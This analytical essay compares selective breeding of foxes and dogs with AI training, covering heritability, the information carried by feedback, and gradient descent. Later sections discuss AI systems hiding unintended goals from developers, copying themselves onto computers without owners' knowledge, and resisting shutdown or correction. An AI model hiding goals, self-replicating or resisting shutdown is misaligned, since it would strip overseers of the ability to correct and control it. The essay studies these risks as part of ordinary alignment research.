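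Elite foxes made up 2% of the selected line in the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut puts their share at 18% in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

The share of elite foxes rose from 18% to 35% in ten generations, which is slower than the breeder's equation would suggest for such strict selection. Parents from the tamest 5% of males and 20% of females are on average about 1.7 standard deviations tamer than the population. With a heritability of 0.35, each generation should gain 0.35 × 1.7 ≈ 0.6 standard deviations. But the whole rise needs a gain of only about half a standard deviation, if tameness follows a bell curve and elite foxes are those above a fixed mark. One likely reason for the slow progress is that the team kept bringing in foxes from commercial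 farms to prevent inbreeding. Eager friendliness may also be less heritable than a defensive reaction.

The foxes' bodies changed along with their behaviour. Ordinary fox pups begin to fear unfamiliar things at six weeks of age, but the selected pups began at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, their resting levels of corticosteroids, stress hormones such as cortisol, were slightly more than half those of a control group. After 28 to 30 generations, the levels had halved again.

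The review *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a comparison in Finland that supports the same conclusion. Foxes from a line selected for tameness were more willing than ordinary farm foxes to eat with a person present, and had less cortisol in their blood both before and after someone caught and restrained them. The groups were small (at most 19 foxes each), but crosses between the two stocks gave intermediate results, as one would expect if the difference was genetic.

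### Where the foxes came from

According to Trut, most of the foxes that founded Belyaev's experiment came from a fur farm in Estonia, and decades of farming had already made them tamer than wild foxes. Popular accounts often say instead that Belyaev tamed wild foxes. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, writes that the work started from "what amounted to a population of wild foxes" and calls the change within six generations astonishingly fast.

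*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the stock back further, to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada. Fur traders there had struggled to breed foxes because most captive foxes would not mate and the females often ate their young. Two farmers solved the problem in the 1880s, and breeders then selected foxes for their coats and probably, to some extent, for calmness, because calm foxes raised more pups. A photograph from 1922 shows a fur promoter holding a silver fox. In 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian fur industry. In 24 of the experiment's foxes, the mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited from the mother, was all of Canadian origin.

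Belyaev selected and combined variants that some farm foxes already carried, so he did not have to wait for new mutations that made foxes friendly. Lord and colleagues think this explains why the foxes changed so quickly. Dog breeders who started with nervous dogs changed the dogs' behaviour in as few as three generations. When Belyaev's institute tried to breed wild river otters in the same way, few of them reproduced in captivity and the project ended.

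Lord and colleagues accept that selection changed the foxes' behaviour and that the selected foxes carry heritable differences in social development. They call the experiment a powerful study of behavioural genetics, but they reject it as a model of how a wild species becomes a domestic one. *Fear and Foxes*, a teaching guide to research on the foxes' genes, adds that if the founders were partly tame, the institute's second line of foxes, bred for aggression, may be more informative. That line may show how quickly selection can undo tameness.

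The other disputed claim is Belyaev's idea that selecting for tameness would also produce the floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats common in domestic animals, a set of traits called the domestication syndrome. If he was right, these traits are a correlated response, like the dairy cow's loss of fertility. Some did become more common. About 12% of the selected foxes had white patches and 9% had curled tails, compared with 1% of unselected foxes in each case. Ears that stayed floppy for longer than usual were very rare in both groups (0.23% of selected foxes and 0.17% of unselected ones).

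But the Canadian breeders had deliberately bred foxes for white markings decades earlier. Both Russian populations were small enough for chance alone to make a variant much more common in one of them. If the same genes caused both tameness and the markings, the tamer foxes within the selected line should have been more likely to have the markings, but no one had shown this. Lord and colleagues also suspect bias, because the staff could see an animal's ears and coat while judging its tameness.

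*Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply by other biologists, accepts some of this history but objects that the critics' criteria are too strict and rule out features that nearly all domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, answer that tameness is the only trait all domestic animals clearly share, and that they share it by definition. On this evidence, a breeder who selects for friendliness has no firm reason to expect any particular set of other changes.

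### What breeding has done to dogs

Defenders of the breeding reply mention dogs more often than foxes, but the evidence from dogs is harder to interpret because nobody ran dog breeding as an experiment. For *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (2022), Morrill, Hekman and colleagues surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs, about half of them purebred, and analysed the DNA of 2,155. For most behavioural traits, genes explained more than 25% of the variation between dogs, while breed explained only 9%.

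Suppose dogs' friendliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and breed explains 9% of the variance. The breed averages then have a standard deviation of 3 points, and scores within a breed have a standard deviation of about 9.5. If one dog comes from a breed that averages 3 points above the mean and another from a breed that averages 3 points below it, the first dog will be friendlier about 67% of the time. Choosing by breed therefore gives a buyer some information about a dog's friendliness, but much less than meeting the dog would.

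Breed was somewhat useful for predicting biddability (how readily a dog responds to human direction) but almost useless for predicting how easily something frightening or annoying would provoke a dog. In mixed-breed dogs, border collie ancestry had a small genetic effect on biddability. Labrador ancestry had no significant effect on how comfortable mixed-breed dogs were around people, despite Labradors' reputation for loving everyone.

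*Highly heritable and functionally relevant breed differences in dog behaviour* (MacLean, Snyder-Mackler and vonHoldt, 2019) compared the average behaviour of 101 breeds and estimated how much of the difference between breeds follows their genetic similarity. The estimates averaged about 0.51, with 0.68 for aggression towards strangers and 0.56 for attachment and attention-seeking. Genes can explain half of the differences between breeds while breed explains little of the difference between two particular dogs, because averaging over many dogs removes most of the variation between individuals. In the example above, the average of 100 dogs from one breed would be accurate to within about a point, so even modest differences between breeds would stand out. Noah Snyder-Mackler co-wrote both papers.

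Both studies relied on owners' reports, and an owner who expects a Labrador to be friendly may describe it that way. Some genetic studies depend on reputation even more directly. *Genome-Wide Association Studies Reveal Neurological Genes for Dog Herding, Predation, Temperament* (Shan, Xu and Brenig, 2021) took its behavioural data from the American Kennel Club's breed descriptions and groups, and found 44 places in the genome associated with herding. This method can find DNA that distinguishes breeds with a history of herding, but it cannot show whether a particular dog herds.

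*Natural Born Detourers*, a study of how dogs learn from people, reports that many readers took the 9% figure as proof that breeds hardly differ in inherited behaviour, and cites the long practical experience of people who use dogs for work as evidence against this. Morrill and colleagues have a narrower explanation for the small differences, which is that modern breeds are less than 160 years old and their breeders have mostly selected for looks. Regions of the genome associated with appearance differ unusually strongly between breeds, while regions associated with behaviour do not. Pedigree breeders therefore selected for appearance and got it, but their results are little evidence of what they could have achieved by selecting for temperament.

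This also makes dogs a weaker example for the breeding reply than they seem. Morrill and colleagues think that the behaviours people associate with breeds developed over thousands of years before the breeds existed. They find little evidence of intentional breeding before about 2,000 years ago, although dogs are more than 10,000 years old. Wolves probably began the change by adapting to live on human refuse, and people may later have fed the dogs they liked. If so, much of the friendliness that all dogs share developed without a breeder choosing the criterion, and that choice is supposed to distinguish breeding from natural selection.

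### Guide dogs

Programmes that breed working dogs have a clearer aim and test the result. Fear is a major reason prospective guide dogs fail training. The review *Holding back the genes* gives heritabilities of 0.46 for fear and 0.44 for success in training, compared with about 0.3 for milk yield. It also reports that guide-dog programmes have used such estimates to raise their success rates.

Other estimates vary widely. *Genetic dissection of complex behaviour traits in German Shepherd dogs* (Friedrich, Strandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports heritabilities between 0 and 0.23 for 13 traits in that breed. In a study of drug-detection dogs, *Genetic dissection of behavioral traits related to successful training*, the heritability of qualifying for work was 0.84 in German shepherds and 0.17 in Labradors, but the standard errors were about 0.3, so the two breeds may not differ. Part of the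 spread comes from how people measure behaviour. A trained tester who puts every dog through the same routine will produce less noise than hundreds of owners filling in a questionnaire, and noise lowers heritability.

More recently, researchers have looked for the genes involved. Dugatkin describes a region of fox chromosome 15 that seems to have changed with domestication and contains a gene of the SorCS family, which affects how connections between nerve cells strengthen and weaken. Omi, Udagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of SORCS1 as a candidate gene associated with canine behavioral traits*, link a gene of the same family to whether guide dogs pass their training. Their first hint came from only 28 dogs, so they repeated the analysis with more. Most behavioural traits, however, depend on many genes, each with a small effect, so no single gene is likely to explain much of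 a dog's success.

A rising pass rate is also weaker evidence that breeding worked than the rising milk yield in the Minnesota herd. Better trainers, an easier test or a stricter choice of puppies would all raise it, and only a comparison with an unselected line in the same kennels could separate their effects from those of breeding. Even so, the high heritability of fear makes a genetic contribution very likely. Schools still train and examine each dog before giving it to a blind person, however good its parents were.

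### Hormones and bites

The 2026 LessWrong post comparing training with breeding offers biological evidence that dogs are aligned with people. It says dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting cortisol than wolves, and respond to human faces with a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. It also says many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most such attacks come from breeds selected for aggression.

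The fox experiment supports part of the claim about stress hormones. Selection for tameness lowered the foxes' corticosteroid levels, and Dugatkin reports that their adrenal glands shrank. Comparisons between dogs and wolves are less reliable because the wolves that dogs descend from are extinct. Lord and colleagues point out that modern wolves have their own evolutionary history, so a difference between them and dogs may be older than domestication. A fair comparison would also need wolves raised the same way as the dogs.

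The role of oxytocin is less settled. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* mentions altered oxytocin regulation as one of several proposed reasons why domestic animals are less aggressive. Other biologists emphasise changes in the brain or a generally weaker response to stress.

In two large studies of dogs, MacLean and colleagues found large inherited differences between breeds in aggression towards strangers, which fits the post's claim about attacks, but Morrill and colleagues found that breed hardly predicts how easily a dog is provoked, which doesn't fit it. Neither study counted attacks. Testing the claim would require counting the bites by each breed, dividing them by the number of dogs of that breed, and finding out what happened just before each bite. A survey of family pets may also miss the most dangerous dogs, because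 people tend to have them put down.

Even if all these claims are true, they don't establish that a dog is aligned with people. Low cortisol near a stranger is a sign that the dog isn't frightened, and oxytocin may be a sign that it enjoys the company. Neither shows whether the dog cares what happens to the stranger, which a developer would also want to know.

### What a friendly animal wants

An animal might be friendly because it has little fear of people, because it likes their company, or because it cares how they fare. In most everyday situations all three lead to the same behaviour. They come apart in situations like these:

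| Situation | Has little fear | Likes company | Cares about the person's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger sits quietly at a distance and offers nothing | Carries on as before | Goes over | Either |
| A sick person needs to be left alone | Either | Stays close | Leaves, if it understands |
| A person is trapped behind a door the animal can open, while someone else offers to stroke it | Either | Goes to be stroked | Opens the door, if it understands |

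The Siberian tests partly separated a lack of fear from a liking for people. According to *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, the breeders first removed fearful and aggressive foxes and only then selected for friendliness. A Class II fox, which puts up with stroking, may just be unafraid. An elite fox that whimpers for attention wants contact, and the enclosure test allowed pups to choose a person over another pup. Trut reports that pups tested in groups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention. Selection had made them friendly to people but not gentle in general, much as Muir's peaceful hens had aggressive brothers.

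Research on dogs separates some of these motives too. The survey by Morrill and colleagues produced separate scores for comfort around people, seeking closeness and being easily provoked, so a dog can be high on one and low on another. *Heritability and Genome-Wide Association Study of Dog Behavioral Phenotypes* (Bhowmik, Cook and colleagues, 2024) tested 615 dogs in commercial kennels and scored fear of people separately from fear of other things. This distinction matters because an animal that has become bold about everything is not especially friendly to people.

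None of these measures captures concern for a person's welfare. The fox breeders never put a pup in a situation where the person's good conflicted with its own enjoyment of contact, so their selection could not favour concern over a liking for company. The maze with red doors had the same problem. Such a test would also be hard to interpret, because a dog that fails to open the door may care about the person but not realise that anything is wrong. A capable AI model is more likely to realise this, which makes such tests more informative for models in one respect, though a model may also recognise that it is being tested.

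The evidence therefore suggests that selection for friendliness can produce an animal that seeks human company for its own sake, which the milk and egg records could not show. There is no comparable evidence that selection has produced an animal that wants what is good for people. Breeders may not mind, since owners usually want a pet that loves company.

### Docility as an easy target

Christiano expects corrigibility to be easier to instil than concern for something complicated, because corrigibility resembles docility. The fox experiments suggest why docility might be easy to select for. A handler can score it in a few minutes by putting a hand in the cage. Many genetic changes can contribute to it, since anything that delays fear or weakens the stress response will help. A fox also needs very little understanding to be docile, and doesn't have to know what people want. A breeder who wanted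 foxes to care whether their keeper would be happy in five years would have to start with some foxes that could think about that.

But corrigibility requires more than docility. A tame fox loses nothing by letting someone stroke it, whereas a corrigible AI would have to let people change it or switch it off even when this prevented it from doing something it was trying to do. An essay published by Human Progress argues that AI is more like a domestic animal than a wild one, and says that an AI should never resist being switched off. Its example of cattle fits awkwardly with this. Cattle are far more docile than their ancestors, but thousands of years of breeding have not removed their instinct for self-preservation, and they fight fiercely at slaughter unless someone stuns them first.

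The example shows that docility in everyday handling may not extend to a situation where the animal has much more at stake and nobody has selected for docility. Christiano tries to address this kind of problem by suggesting that developers train on unusual situations, including ones where the AI seems to be unobserved. The example doesn't show that breeding for calm at slaughter would fail, because farmers have had little reason to select for it. Cattle also inherited their instinct from wild ancestors, while an AI need not start with one.

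Docility can also be the wrong target. A guide dog has to obey its owner, but it must refuse a command to step into traffic. Schools breed for low fear, then train each dog to obey and to refuse dangerous commands. If AI is similar, a simple disposition such as docility might be a good foundation, but developers would have to add judgement about when to refuse. That judgement is closer to the complicated kind of target that Christiano hoped to avoid.

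### AI as a domestic species

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich apply the idea of domestication to AI development as a whole. They are replying to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition between companies and armies is a form of natural selection and will favour selfish AI systems. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but those conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Blind selection tends to favour creatures that look after themselves, whereas dog breeders have often favoured meek animals by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding.

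Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. Today's AI systems are domesticated by this test, since people decide which systems to build, copy and release. Boudry and Friederich warn that this doesn't make them safe, because the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. An army that kept improving its deadliest weapons would also be domesticating them, just as some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness.

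They also warn about AI systems "going feral". If systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money, selection would favour those best at surviving and spreading, and Hendrycks's prediction might come true. They add that intelligent systems might instead plan their own development. Selection would then not be blind, but it would no longer serve human purposes either.

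Dogs complicate this picture because most are feral by the same test. Morrill and colleagues note that more than 80% of the world's nearly one billion dogs live and breed outside human control. These dogs have not turned back into wolves. One reason may be that people still influence which dogs survive, by feeding the ones they tolerate and killing the ones that bite. An AI system that copied itself onto computers without their owners' knowledge would escape even this pressure.

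Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an intelligent AI might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. They reply that an AI would hide selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it is meant to explain. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, whose argument depends on selection producing the selfishness, but a weaker answer to the argument from human evolution, in which an AI acquires an unintended goal by accident. The AI could have a reason to hide any such goal, selfish or not, if its developers would train the goal away once they discovered it. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave aside the related idea that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal.

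### The species nobody domesticated

Friendly dogs may also be a biased sample. Matthew Barnett, who had criticised how writers on AI risk use analogies, used golden retrievers as a counterpart to the lions and chimpanzees in other people's comparisons. A commenter replied that golden retrievers were the more cherry-picked example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. The commenter allowed that people may usually succeed when they try, but said that each domestication took a long time and is still incomplete.

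Barnett answered that there are reasons to prefer either comparison. As far as he could tell, researchers don't routinely breed chimpanzees selectively, whereas developers do select AI systems for good behaviour. He therefore thought AI training looked much more like selective breeding than like putting a wild animal in someone's home. But he objected to people choosing analogies selectively, and he wanted them to be far more rigorous in using analogies, not just to replace one animal with another.

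The commenter's figure has the wrong denominator, since nobody has tried to domesticate most species. A better denominator is the number of serious attempts, including those that failed and left no breed behind. Trut's team reports two attempts. Of 50 wild-caught otters, only eight contributed offspring to the next generation, and only 14% of wild-caught grey rats had young that lived to adulthood. In both cases, and on the early Canadian fox farms, the difficulty was getting wild animals to breed in captivity at all, which must happen before anyone can select for tameness. AI developers have no comparable difficulty.

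Another failure is more relevant to AI. Fur farmers tried for decades to breed foxes that would have young more than once a year, and never succeeded. Trut attributes this to natural selection, which had left almost no genetic variation in the foxes' breeding season. A few of Belyaev's own vixens mated twice in a year, but in 40 years no pup from a mating outside the normal season survived to adulthood. The farmers chose their criterion freely and applied it for a long time, but they could only select among the foxes they had, which had the genetic variation needed to breed for friendliness but not for a second litter.

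## How much the feedback specifies: breeding compared with gradient descent

A breeder who wants tamer foxes can't change an existing fox, only decide whether it will have pups. That decision carries very little information about which of the fox's genes favor tameness.

In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia defends AI training by arguing that human evolution had very sparse feedback, while AI developers can supply as much as they like. Feedback is sparse when it arrives rarely and as a single score, and dense when it covers many details of behaviour. Evolution made some gene variants more common and others less, but nothing in that process specified which drives a creature should have. Many sets of drives would have spread genes well enough in the ancestral environment, so accidents of that environment determined which set humans got. A language model, by contrast, has to match billions of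 examples of what comes next in a text, and Simplicia argues that this leaves few possible solutions. The simplest program that predicts web text probably just predicts it, without doing so to serve some further purpose.

If she is right, human evolution is a warning about sparse feedback, not about training in general. But breeding also gives sparse feedback, and breeders still produced friendly foxes.

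### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such questions can pick out one item from eight. A breeder who keeps the best animal from each group of eight therefore supplies at most

log₂ 8 = 3 bits

per chosen parent. The Siberian team bred from about 5% of its male foxes and 20% of its females, which comes to 4.3 bits for each father and 2.3 for each mother. Along a single line of descent, 35 generations of this add up to about 116 bits. These are upper limits, because part of an animal's score reflects luck or upbringing, and that part says nothing about its genes.

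A pass/fail reward supplies at most 1 bit of information per attempt, and less when the result is predictable. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the average attempt supplies 0.08 bits, because nearly every result is the expected failure.

Training on text supplies far more information than breeding does. Before each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every possible token, and its loss depends on the probability it gave to the one that came next. A token given a probability of 1 in 4 supplies 2 bits. If that is the average, 1,000 tokens supply 2,000 bits, and two or three sentences supply as many as selection did over the fox's whole line of ancestors.

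Many of those bits are useless to the developer because they concern people's names, spelling or an author's choice between two synonyms. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compares the information a model gets from examples with what it gets from reinforcement learning. When a model learns from examples, nothing marks which features matter, so it has to absorb all of them. In reinforcement learning, the useful information is entirely in the reward, which provides at most *k* bits for *k* pass/fail attempts, but all of those bits concern success at the task.

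Both methods adjust every network parameter in an ordinary training run, so sparse feedback can look dense. A single pass/fail result doesn't show which step of an attempt was responsible. In the simplest methods, a success makes every step in that attempt more likely, including the pointless ones. Over many attempts, the useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, and the effects on the rest roughly cancel. Breeding sorts genes in a similar way. A chosen cow passes on bad variants along with good ones, but each generation reshuffles them, so selection can gradually separate the two.

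DNA testing helps breeders make better-informed decisions, but they still act on the herd only by choosing which animals become parents. A bull passes on a random half of its DNA, no matter how much the breeder knows about that DNA.

### Two update rules

In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande published an equation for how selection changes several traits at once:

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄

z̄ is the list of average trait values in the population, and Δz̄ is how much each average changes in a generation. W̄ is the population's average fitness. ∇ln W̄ is the slope of ln W̄ with respect to each trait's average, which is positive if slightly raising that average would raise W̄. In a breeding programme, fitness depends on which individuals the breeder allows to reproduce. G is a table of the additive genetic variance in each trait and the genetic covariance between each pair of traits. With a single trait,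 Lande's equation reduces to the breeder's equation.

Gradient descent follows a similar rule:

Δθ = −η ∇L

θ is the list of the network's parameters, L is the loss, and η is the step size. The minus sign is there because training lowers a loss, whereas selection raises fitness.

Breeding and gradient descent both take small steps that improve the score from the system's current state. Neither can go through a worse region to reach a better one, so the end point can depend on the starting point. Neither equation contains a term for what the animal or the model wants. This supports the fourth premise of the evolution argument, that improving a system's score does not by itself make the score the system's goal. But the equations also don't show that the goal will differ from the score.

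The main difference is G. Suppose a dog breeder scores willingness to approach strangers. The genetic variance in this trait is 4, the variance in barking is also 4, and the covariance between them is 2. Selection favours approach with a slope of 0.5 and ignores barking. Then

change in approach = (4 × 0.5) + (2 × 0) = 2

change in barking = (2 × 0.5) + (4 × 0) = 1

The dogs bark more although nobody selected for barking. If there were no genetic variance in the tendency to approach, its genetic covariance with barking would also be zero, and neither trait would change, however strictly the breeder selected. Fur farmers had this problem when they tried to get foxes to breed twice a year.

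Plain gradient descent has no such table. It multiplies every slope by the same step size, η, though common refinements give each parameter its own. It also needs no variation, because it calculates the effect of a change that no copy of the network has had. Random mutation followed by selection can approximate the same step on average, at least in simplified models with a fixed score and very small mutations. But most random changes are nearly useless, because in a network with a billion parameters, typically only about one part in 40,000 of a random change's length lies along the best direction. Writers on LessWrong disagree about how much this approximate equivalence proves, since real populations split into separate species and the randomness in gradient descent has a different form.

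### Side effects in a network

Comparing the two rules directly can mislead, because Lande's equation describes traits and the rule for gradient descent describes parameters. The Price equation, a general result from genetics, helps to put them on the same footing. If offspring resemble their parents on average, it gives

change in average trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

When tamer foxes have more pups than others, the two covary and average tameness rises.

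A single network has no population, but an analogous equation holds for any measurable property of its behaviour. For a small training step,

change in property ≈ η × (slopes of the property · slopes of the score)

The dot means that one multiplies the two slopes for each parameter and adds up the results. Suppose a network has two parameters and a developer rewards politeness. Politeness has slopes of 3 and 1, and the tendency to agree with the user has slopes of 2 and −1. With a step size of 0.01,

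change in politeness = 0.01 × (3 × 3 + 1 × 1) = 0.10

change in agreement = 0.01 × (2 × 3 + (−1) × 1) = 0.05

Rewarding politeness has made the model more inclined to agree, because both traits depend on the same parameters. This is a network's version of a correlated response. Something like G links the network's traits, but it arises from shared parameters instead of shared genes. Gradient descent adjusts parameters precisely, but that doesn't prevent the side effects seen in breeding, because changing the parameters behind one trait can also change other traits the developer cares about.

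The equation can predict a side effect before the step that causes it, but, like the dairy breeder's formula, only for a property that someone has thought to measure. It also assumes very small steps and an exact slope, which real training only approximates.

Reinforcement learning, unlike learning from examples, needs some variation to work on, because a reward can't reinforce an action that the model never takes. A breeder likewise can't select a fox that was never born. Suppose one parameter controls how likely a model is to take some action, through a logistic (S-shaped) curve, and let *p* be the current probability. If the action earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the average push on the parameter is *p*(1 − *p*). If the developer instead trains on an example of the action, the push is 1 − *p*. For an action that the model takes half the time, the pushes are 0.25 and 0.5.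 For one that it takes 1% of the time, they are 0.0099 and 0.99, so the push from the example is 100 times larger.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in small language models that play chess. They trained the models on human games, then on examples of reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also strengthened some wrong ones. A rare behaviour can therefore become common, though the model usually needs good training beforehand. Shen, Li and colleagues note that when a language model starts from random parameters, rewards are so rare that reinforcement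 learning alone isn't yet practical.

### The genome and the brain

Selection changes minds indirectly, by changing the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most 6 billion bits, or roughly 750 megabytes. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, too many for the genome to specify individually. The genome affects how the brain grows and which experiences are rewarding, and the brain then learns from whatever happens to it.

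Natural selection could therefore influence what people want only indirectly. A gene variant that made sweet things taste better could spread, but selection never corrected a particular thought or habit in a living person. Its feedback was the number of descendants that person left, and it affected only which genes were common in later generations.

Breeders also influence behavior only indirectly. If a dog bites, they can't alter whatever in its brain led to the bite, so they breed from another dog. A trainer can work on the dog itself, and guide-dog schools use both breeding and training. When a language model gives a bad answer, gradient descent changes the connections that produced it, and can do so again minutes later.

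That is an advantage for AI developers, but it doesn't give them direct control over goals. Gradient descent changes connections so that the outputs score better, and many arrangements of connections give the same outputs. Developers usually can't tell which arrangement training has produced.

AI training can also have more than one level. In reinforcement learning from human ratings, developers often train a separate network to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward. This network has a role like that of the brain's reward system, and its mistakes pass into the model. A trained model also learns from the documents and results it encounters during a long task, much as an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent has not corrected any aims the model forms along the way.

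Another version of the comparison matches AI research as a whole to evolution, and one training run to one lifetime. Researchers try many reward schemes and keep those that give good models. There are then two possible gaps, one between what the model pursues and what earned reward, and another between what it pursues and what its developers intended. Humans show both, since they pursue neither maximum pleasure nor maximum fitness. The parallel is weaker for the second gap, because researchers can stop a run halfway, look at what the model is doing and change the reward, while evolution makes no such corrections during a person's childhood.

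### Learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, concludes from the difference between genome and brain that we should compare AI training with what one person learns in a lifetime. In both cases, learning acts directly on the system that does the thinking, and that system has an enormous number of adjustable connections. Human learning also provides more evidence than evolution, because our species evolved only once, in conditions nobody can now observe, while billions of people have learned their values in different circumstances and can be studied today. As a rough estimate, Pope gave human learning about 60% of the weight as evidence on this question, evolution 4%, and everything else 36%. Pope later wrote that the weights had shifted considerably towards current results in machine learning.

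Pope thinks the human evidence is fairly encouraging. People's values have a lot in common with what they found rewarding as they grew up. Someone who loved dogs as a child probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that gaining great power would change this.

But people don't pursue reward itself, as Pope acknowledges. Most people wouldn't press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure forever but killed someone they love. In AI terms, this is an inner alignment failure, because the learned goal (the loved one's life) differs from the criterion that shaped it (reward in the brain). Pope's comparison therefore supports the evolution argument's claim that such a gap is normal, but differs from it on how strange the resulting goals will be. The example is reassuring because we share the values of the person who refuses the button, but a developer might not be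 reassured by a model that refused to give up some learned goal.

Critics asked what the target of human learning is. One reply in the discussion of Pope's post called it somewhat indeterminate, but suggested something like learning the things that had helped ancestors spread their genes, such as cooperation and a fear of death. By that standard, people turn out well. But it is easy to list such drives after seeing which ones people have. One critic also drew a more pessimistic lesson from the list, suggesting that evolution may have settled on these targets because fitness itself was too hard. Evolution could search for easier targets because it had a vast number of tries and little was at stake in any single failure. Developers of a very capable AI may not be able to do the same.

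Another critic imagined a snake with human intelligence that grew up in human society. Pope agreed that the snake would probably end up with very different values than a human child with the same experiences, because its brain would reward different things. So evolution greatly influenced human values through the reward system. Pope's 4% measured how much we can learn about AI from evolution, not how much evolution contributed to human nature.

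According to the 2026 LessWrong post that compares training with breeding, the comparison with a lifetime leaves out that an AI developer sets the criterion, as a breeder does, whereas nobody chooses what the brain finds rewarding.

| Process | What changes | What the feedback covers | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genome | Surviving offspring | Nobody |
| Breeding | Genome | Traits the breeder records | Breeder |
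| Learning in a lifetime | Brain | Food, pain, company and much else | Mostly genes, partly parents and teachers |
| Predicting text | Network | Every token | Developer, by choosing the text |
| Reinforcement learning on results | Network | The finished attempt | Developer |

No biological process matches AI training in every respect. Breeding is the better guide to what people can achieve by choosing the criterion, and childhood to what frequent feedback can do to a mind. Neither shows what happens when people choose the criterion and the feedback is also frequent. The case for optimism assumes that the two advantages add up.

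### What dense feedback leaves open

Simplicia's argument works only if dense feedback narrows down the goal as well as the behaviour. In the maze example, every door in training is red. If the developer marked the correct turn at every junction rather than giving a single reward at the end, the program would get hundreds of bits per maze instead of one and learn much faster. It would still get no information about whether to seek doors or red things, because the correct turn is the same for both. One maze with a blue door would provide that information, which even a million more mazes with red doors would not.

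Feedback can be dense by covering each attempt in detail or by covering many different kinds of situation. Only the second kind of density separates goals that agree in the usual cases. Text from the web is dense in both ways, and the immense range of situations it covers includes many in which people with different motives act differently. This makes Simplicia's argument strongest for the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But there the argument only supports the conclusion that the model becomes a good predictor, and predicting an honest person's next sentence is different from being honest.

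When several solutions fit the training data, the outcome depends on which ones the training method tends to find. Simplicia appeals to a theory that networks favour simple functions. Training would then be roughly like starting with all possible networks, weighted towards simple ones, and discarding those that don't fit the data. This would favour the intended goal if it were also the simplest one that fits. It may not be in the maze, where "go to the red thing" is probably simpler than "go to the door".

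Feedback on ordinary photographs can leave an image classifier's behavior on other images unspecified. A network that labels those photographs well may give nonsense answers for images altered to fool it. Simplicia admits that this is worrying, because it means the network doesn't process images as people do. But researchers have made progress by adding altered images to the training data, and the images that fool the improved networks tend to affect human perception too. This remedy relies on training with the cases that revealed the problem, which is harder when nobody knows what those cases are.

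### How much reinforcement learning models now get

When Simplicia describes how predicting text leads to a harmless predictor, Doomimir replies that the developers then immediately subjected it to reinforcement learning. She answers that little reinforcement learning is needed. If most of the search happens while the model is learning to imitate human text, then adding "a little bit of reinforcement learning for steering" seems much less dangerous to her than using reward to produce the system's main abilities.

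That description was fair when Davis wrote the dialogue in 2024, but it has since become less accurate. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, learning to predict text (pretraining) took 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Companies then began applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to pretrained models, as Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of its progress came from later stages of training.

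Figures from a December 2026 post by Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, show how much those stages can add. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. According to a Chinese news report on the post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137.

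Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that reinforcement learning and other later training of its coding model used more compute than pretraining the base model. A specialised coding model may not be typical, but Shen and colleagues' chess experiments suggest that the share should grow with the total compute budget. In a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget increased.

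Pretraining still matters. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes other methods in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Shen and colleagues found that pretraining loss predicts how well a model performs after a given amount of reinforcement learning.

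Compute is also a poor measure of how much a model learns from each stage. A single attempt in modern reinforcement learning can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a pass/fail score supplies at most one bit for the whole attempt. At 2 bits per token, pretraining on 100,000 tokens of text supplies 200,000 bits. A company could use half its compute for reinforcement learning and still get nearly all the bits from text, so Simplicia may still be right about where most of the bits come from.

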